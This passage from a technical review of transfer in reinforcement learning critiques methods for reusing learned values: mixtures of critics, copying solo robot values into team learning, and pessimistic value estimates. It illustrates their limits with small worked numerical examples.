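Sahabandu and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 22.76 times, which is the product of the saving in episodes (10.44 times) and the saving in time per 100 episodes (2.18 times). This product would be the true saving in time if every episode took equally long, but early episodes are usually the longest because the agent hasn't found the way yet.

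The baseline reached its best result near the end of its 100 episodes in every task, so it was probably still improving. The experiments show faster early learning, but not which method would perform better with more training.

A weighted average of fixed critics can't represent every value function, which is likely to limit how well the method can perform. Suppose a clear spot is worth 10 and a spot beside an obstacle is worth 6. One critic was trained with an obstacle beside the first of two spots, so its values are 6 and 10. The other was trained with an obstacle beside the second, so its values are 10 and 6. With both obstacles present, the correct values are 6 and 6, which add up to 12, but any weighted average of the two critics adds up to 16. Equal weights give 8 and 8, which still ranks the spots correctly, and this may be why the method works on tasks of this kind. If the ranking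 is wrong, however, more training doesn't help, because the critics never change. The paper's theorems show that the weights and the policy converge, but they don't guarantee that the resulting policy is good.

A more basic flaw is that the update rule doesn't favour accurate critics. The term in square brackets averages zero for a critic that is exactly right, but at γ = 0.9 it averages 0.5 for one that is too low by 5 in every state, so the inaccurate critic gains weight at the expense of the accurate one. The paper's pseudocode reverses the signs of the two value terms, which would favour critics that are too high rather than accurate ones. The results support starting from a mixture of old critics, but they don't show that the rule finds the right mixture.

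### Values learned alone

Robots often learn alone before they join a team. Suppose a household has trained one robot vacuum cleaner and buys a second. Most of what the first robot knows about the house still applies, except where the two can get in each other's way. Hu and colleagues study this case in their paper on sparse interactions. Their simplest method sets each robot's value for a joint action to the value it learned alone for its own part:

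Qᵢ(s, a) = qᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where sᵢ and aᵢ are robot i's own state and action. The team then keeps learning with an algorithm that computes an equilibrium in each state.

These values are wrong at a narrow doorway. Two robots that meet there have each learned that the best action is to go through, so they collide. The selective version therefore copies values only in states where the robot's surroundings behave much as they did when it was alone. To decide where that is, Hu and colleagues first define a distance between two states within one task:

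d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γK ]

K is the cost of turning the next-state probabilities of one state into those of the other, when shifting probability between two states costs their distance d. The change in a state is then

D(s) = √( Σ (d_team(s, s′) − d_alone(s, s′))² )

where the sum runs over all other states s′. The robots estimate the team's dynamics from 100 episodes of random movement, and copy values wherever D is at most a fifth of its largest value.

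Hu and colleagues tested two methods of copying values on grid worlds with two to four robots. In one two-robot map, three standard algorithms still earned a negative average reward per step after 2,000 episodes. With either copying method, the average reward was between about 3.2 and 4.2. In a three-robot map, the robots ended at 2.3, 1.8 and 1.8, close to the best possible 2.5, 2.0 and 2.0.

Selective copying was only slightly better than copying everywhere. The wrong values at doorways evidently did limited harm, because the team kept learning and corrected them after collisions. In the four-robot map, copying everywhere cut the running time from 410 seconds to 112, and selective copying cut it to 81.

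The measure D can miss important changes because it compares distances between states, and some changes leave all the distances the same. If the cart's reward moves from the workshop to the bay, the two states still differ by 1 in reward, so D is zero. D is also zero if "push" and "wait" swap effects, because the distance uses a maximum over actions. In both cases the rule would copy every stored value, and the old policy would lose 9 out of a possible 10. Neither change occurs in the grid worlds, where the robots only get in each other's way.

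Liu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Value Function Transfer for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on N-Step Returns*, looked for a measure that is cheap enough for large state spaces, such as images. They let the robots follow their solo policies in the team task and record the discounted reward over the next N steps. The change in a state is the difference between this N-step return and the value learned alone:

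D(sᵢ) = |N-step return in the team − qᵢ(sᵢ, πᵢ)|

Where D is at most a threshold τ, the robot simply follows its solo policy. The team learns only in the remaining states.

In a grid world with one doorway, the measure identified four states next to the doorway, and in the final policy one robot needed team learning in only two states. In a game where several slow predators chase a faster prey, QMIX alone needed about 270,000 steps, more than three times as many as with the selective method. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the agents control the ghosts, VDN alone needed about 130,000 steps. It needed about 50,000 when a team network was first pre-trained on the solo values, and about 25,000 with the selective method. Final rewards also improved.

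Liu and colleagues also varied τ in the predator game. Raising it from 2 to 3 and then 5 improved both the initial and the final results, because the predators reused more of what they knew. At 7, both results dropped, and the predators could hardly learn. The same solo values therefore helped or harmed learning depending on τ, and a developer who tunes τ by trial and error needs several training runs on the target task.

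The threshold is hard to set because D isn't zero even when nothing has changed. A machine that gives a reward of 1 per step has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9, but its ten-step return is only 6.5. The difference of 3.5 is the discounted reward that comes after step ten. Setting the threshold high enough to allow for this difference would leave real changes of the same size undetected.

The rule also can't detect what a team could gain by acting differently. A robot alone with the heavy cart learns that the bay is worth 0 and that waiting is as good as any other action. When two such robots meet, both wait, so the N-step return is 0 and D is 0. Under the rule, this means nothing has changed, so the robots follow their solo policies and never learn to push together. Hu and colleagues' measure also misses the change, because a waiting robot sees the cart stay put whether it is alone or with another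 waiting robot. But their robots keep learning in every state, so they can still discover by experiment what they can do together.

### Pessimistic estimates

All of the methods so far can correct mistakes through further learning, at least in some states. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, consider a single agent that gets no data from the target task and has to act on what it knows. They recommend estimates that are never too high. Let f(π) be an estimate of policy π's value that is at most its true value V_T^π, let π_f be the policy with the highest estimate, and let π∗ be the truly best policy. Then

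V_T^π∗ − V_T^π_f ≤ V_T^π∗ − f(π_f) ≤ V_T^π∗ − f(π∗)

The first step holds because f never exceeds the true value, and the second holds because π_f has the highest estimate. The transfer loss is therefore at most the amount by which f underestimates the best policy's value. How much f underestimates other policies does not affect this bound.

To construct f, Zhang and colleagues assume that both tasks have the same rewards and that the target's transition probabilities lie within a known distance Γ of the source's. The estimate is the policy's value under the worst dynamics within that distance. With several source tasks, one of their algorithms averages these pessimistic values at each update, and the other takes the highest. Since none of the values overestimates the policy's value in the target task, neither does the highest. They argue that the second algorithm avoids negative transfer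 because adding a source task can raise the estimate but never lower it.

The guarantee improves with every source task, but the policy may not. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes and gets a reward of 1 if it arrives. In the target task, it arrives with probability 0.5 on route A and 0.4 on route B. Γ is 0.2, so each pessimistic estimate is the arrival probability in the source task minus 0.2.

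| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| First source, probability | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First source, pessimistic estimate | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second source, probability | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Second source, pessimistic estimate | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Higher of the two estimates | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Target, true probability | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With only the first source, the robot takes route A. Adding the second source causes negative transfer in the ordinary sense, because the robot switches to route B and arrives less often, even though every estimate is valid and the guaranteed success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

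In one experiment, a robot can search for empty cans or wait for someone to bring one, and a failed search drains its battery. Searches succeeded 85–90% of the time in seven source tasks but only 10% in the target task. Methods without pessimism searched at both battery levels and did badly, while the pessimistic ones tended to wait. Zhang and colleagues report a 195% improvement. But they set Γ to 0.8, just enough to cover the largest difference in success rates, and someone with no data from the target task would have to guess that value.

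A second experiment used a small grid of slippery ice. Two source tasks were close to the target, at distances of 0.01 and 0.02, and one was far, at 0.3. Taking the highest pessimistic value gave better results than averaging because the far source pulled the average down.

If Γ is too small, the estimates may be too high and the guarantee no longer holds. A Γ that is too large makes the agent avoid risks that would have earned it more reward, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple averaging over tasks may then do better. At the largest possible Γ, the worst case is the same whatever the agent does next, so only immediate rewards affect its choice.

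Pessimistic values are also a poor starting point for an agent that will keep learning. The agent would avoid the actions these values underrate and so never correct the estimates, like the agent that kept pressing the right button. The upper bounds of Lecarpentier and colleagues are safer for this purpose because they encourage exploration.
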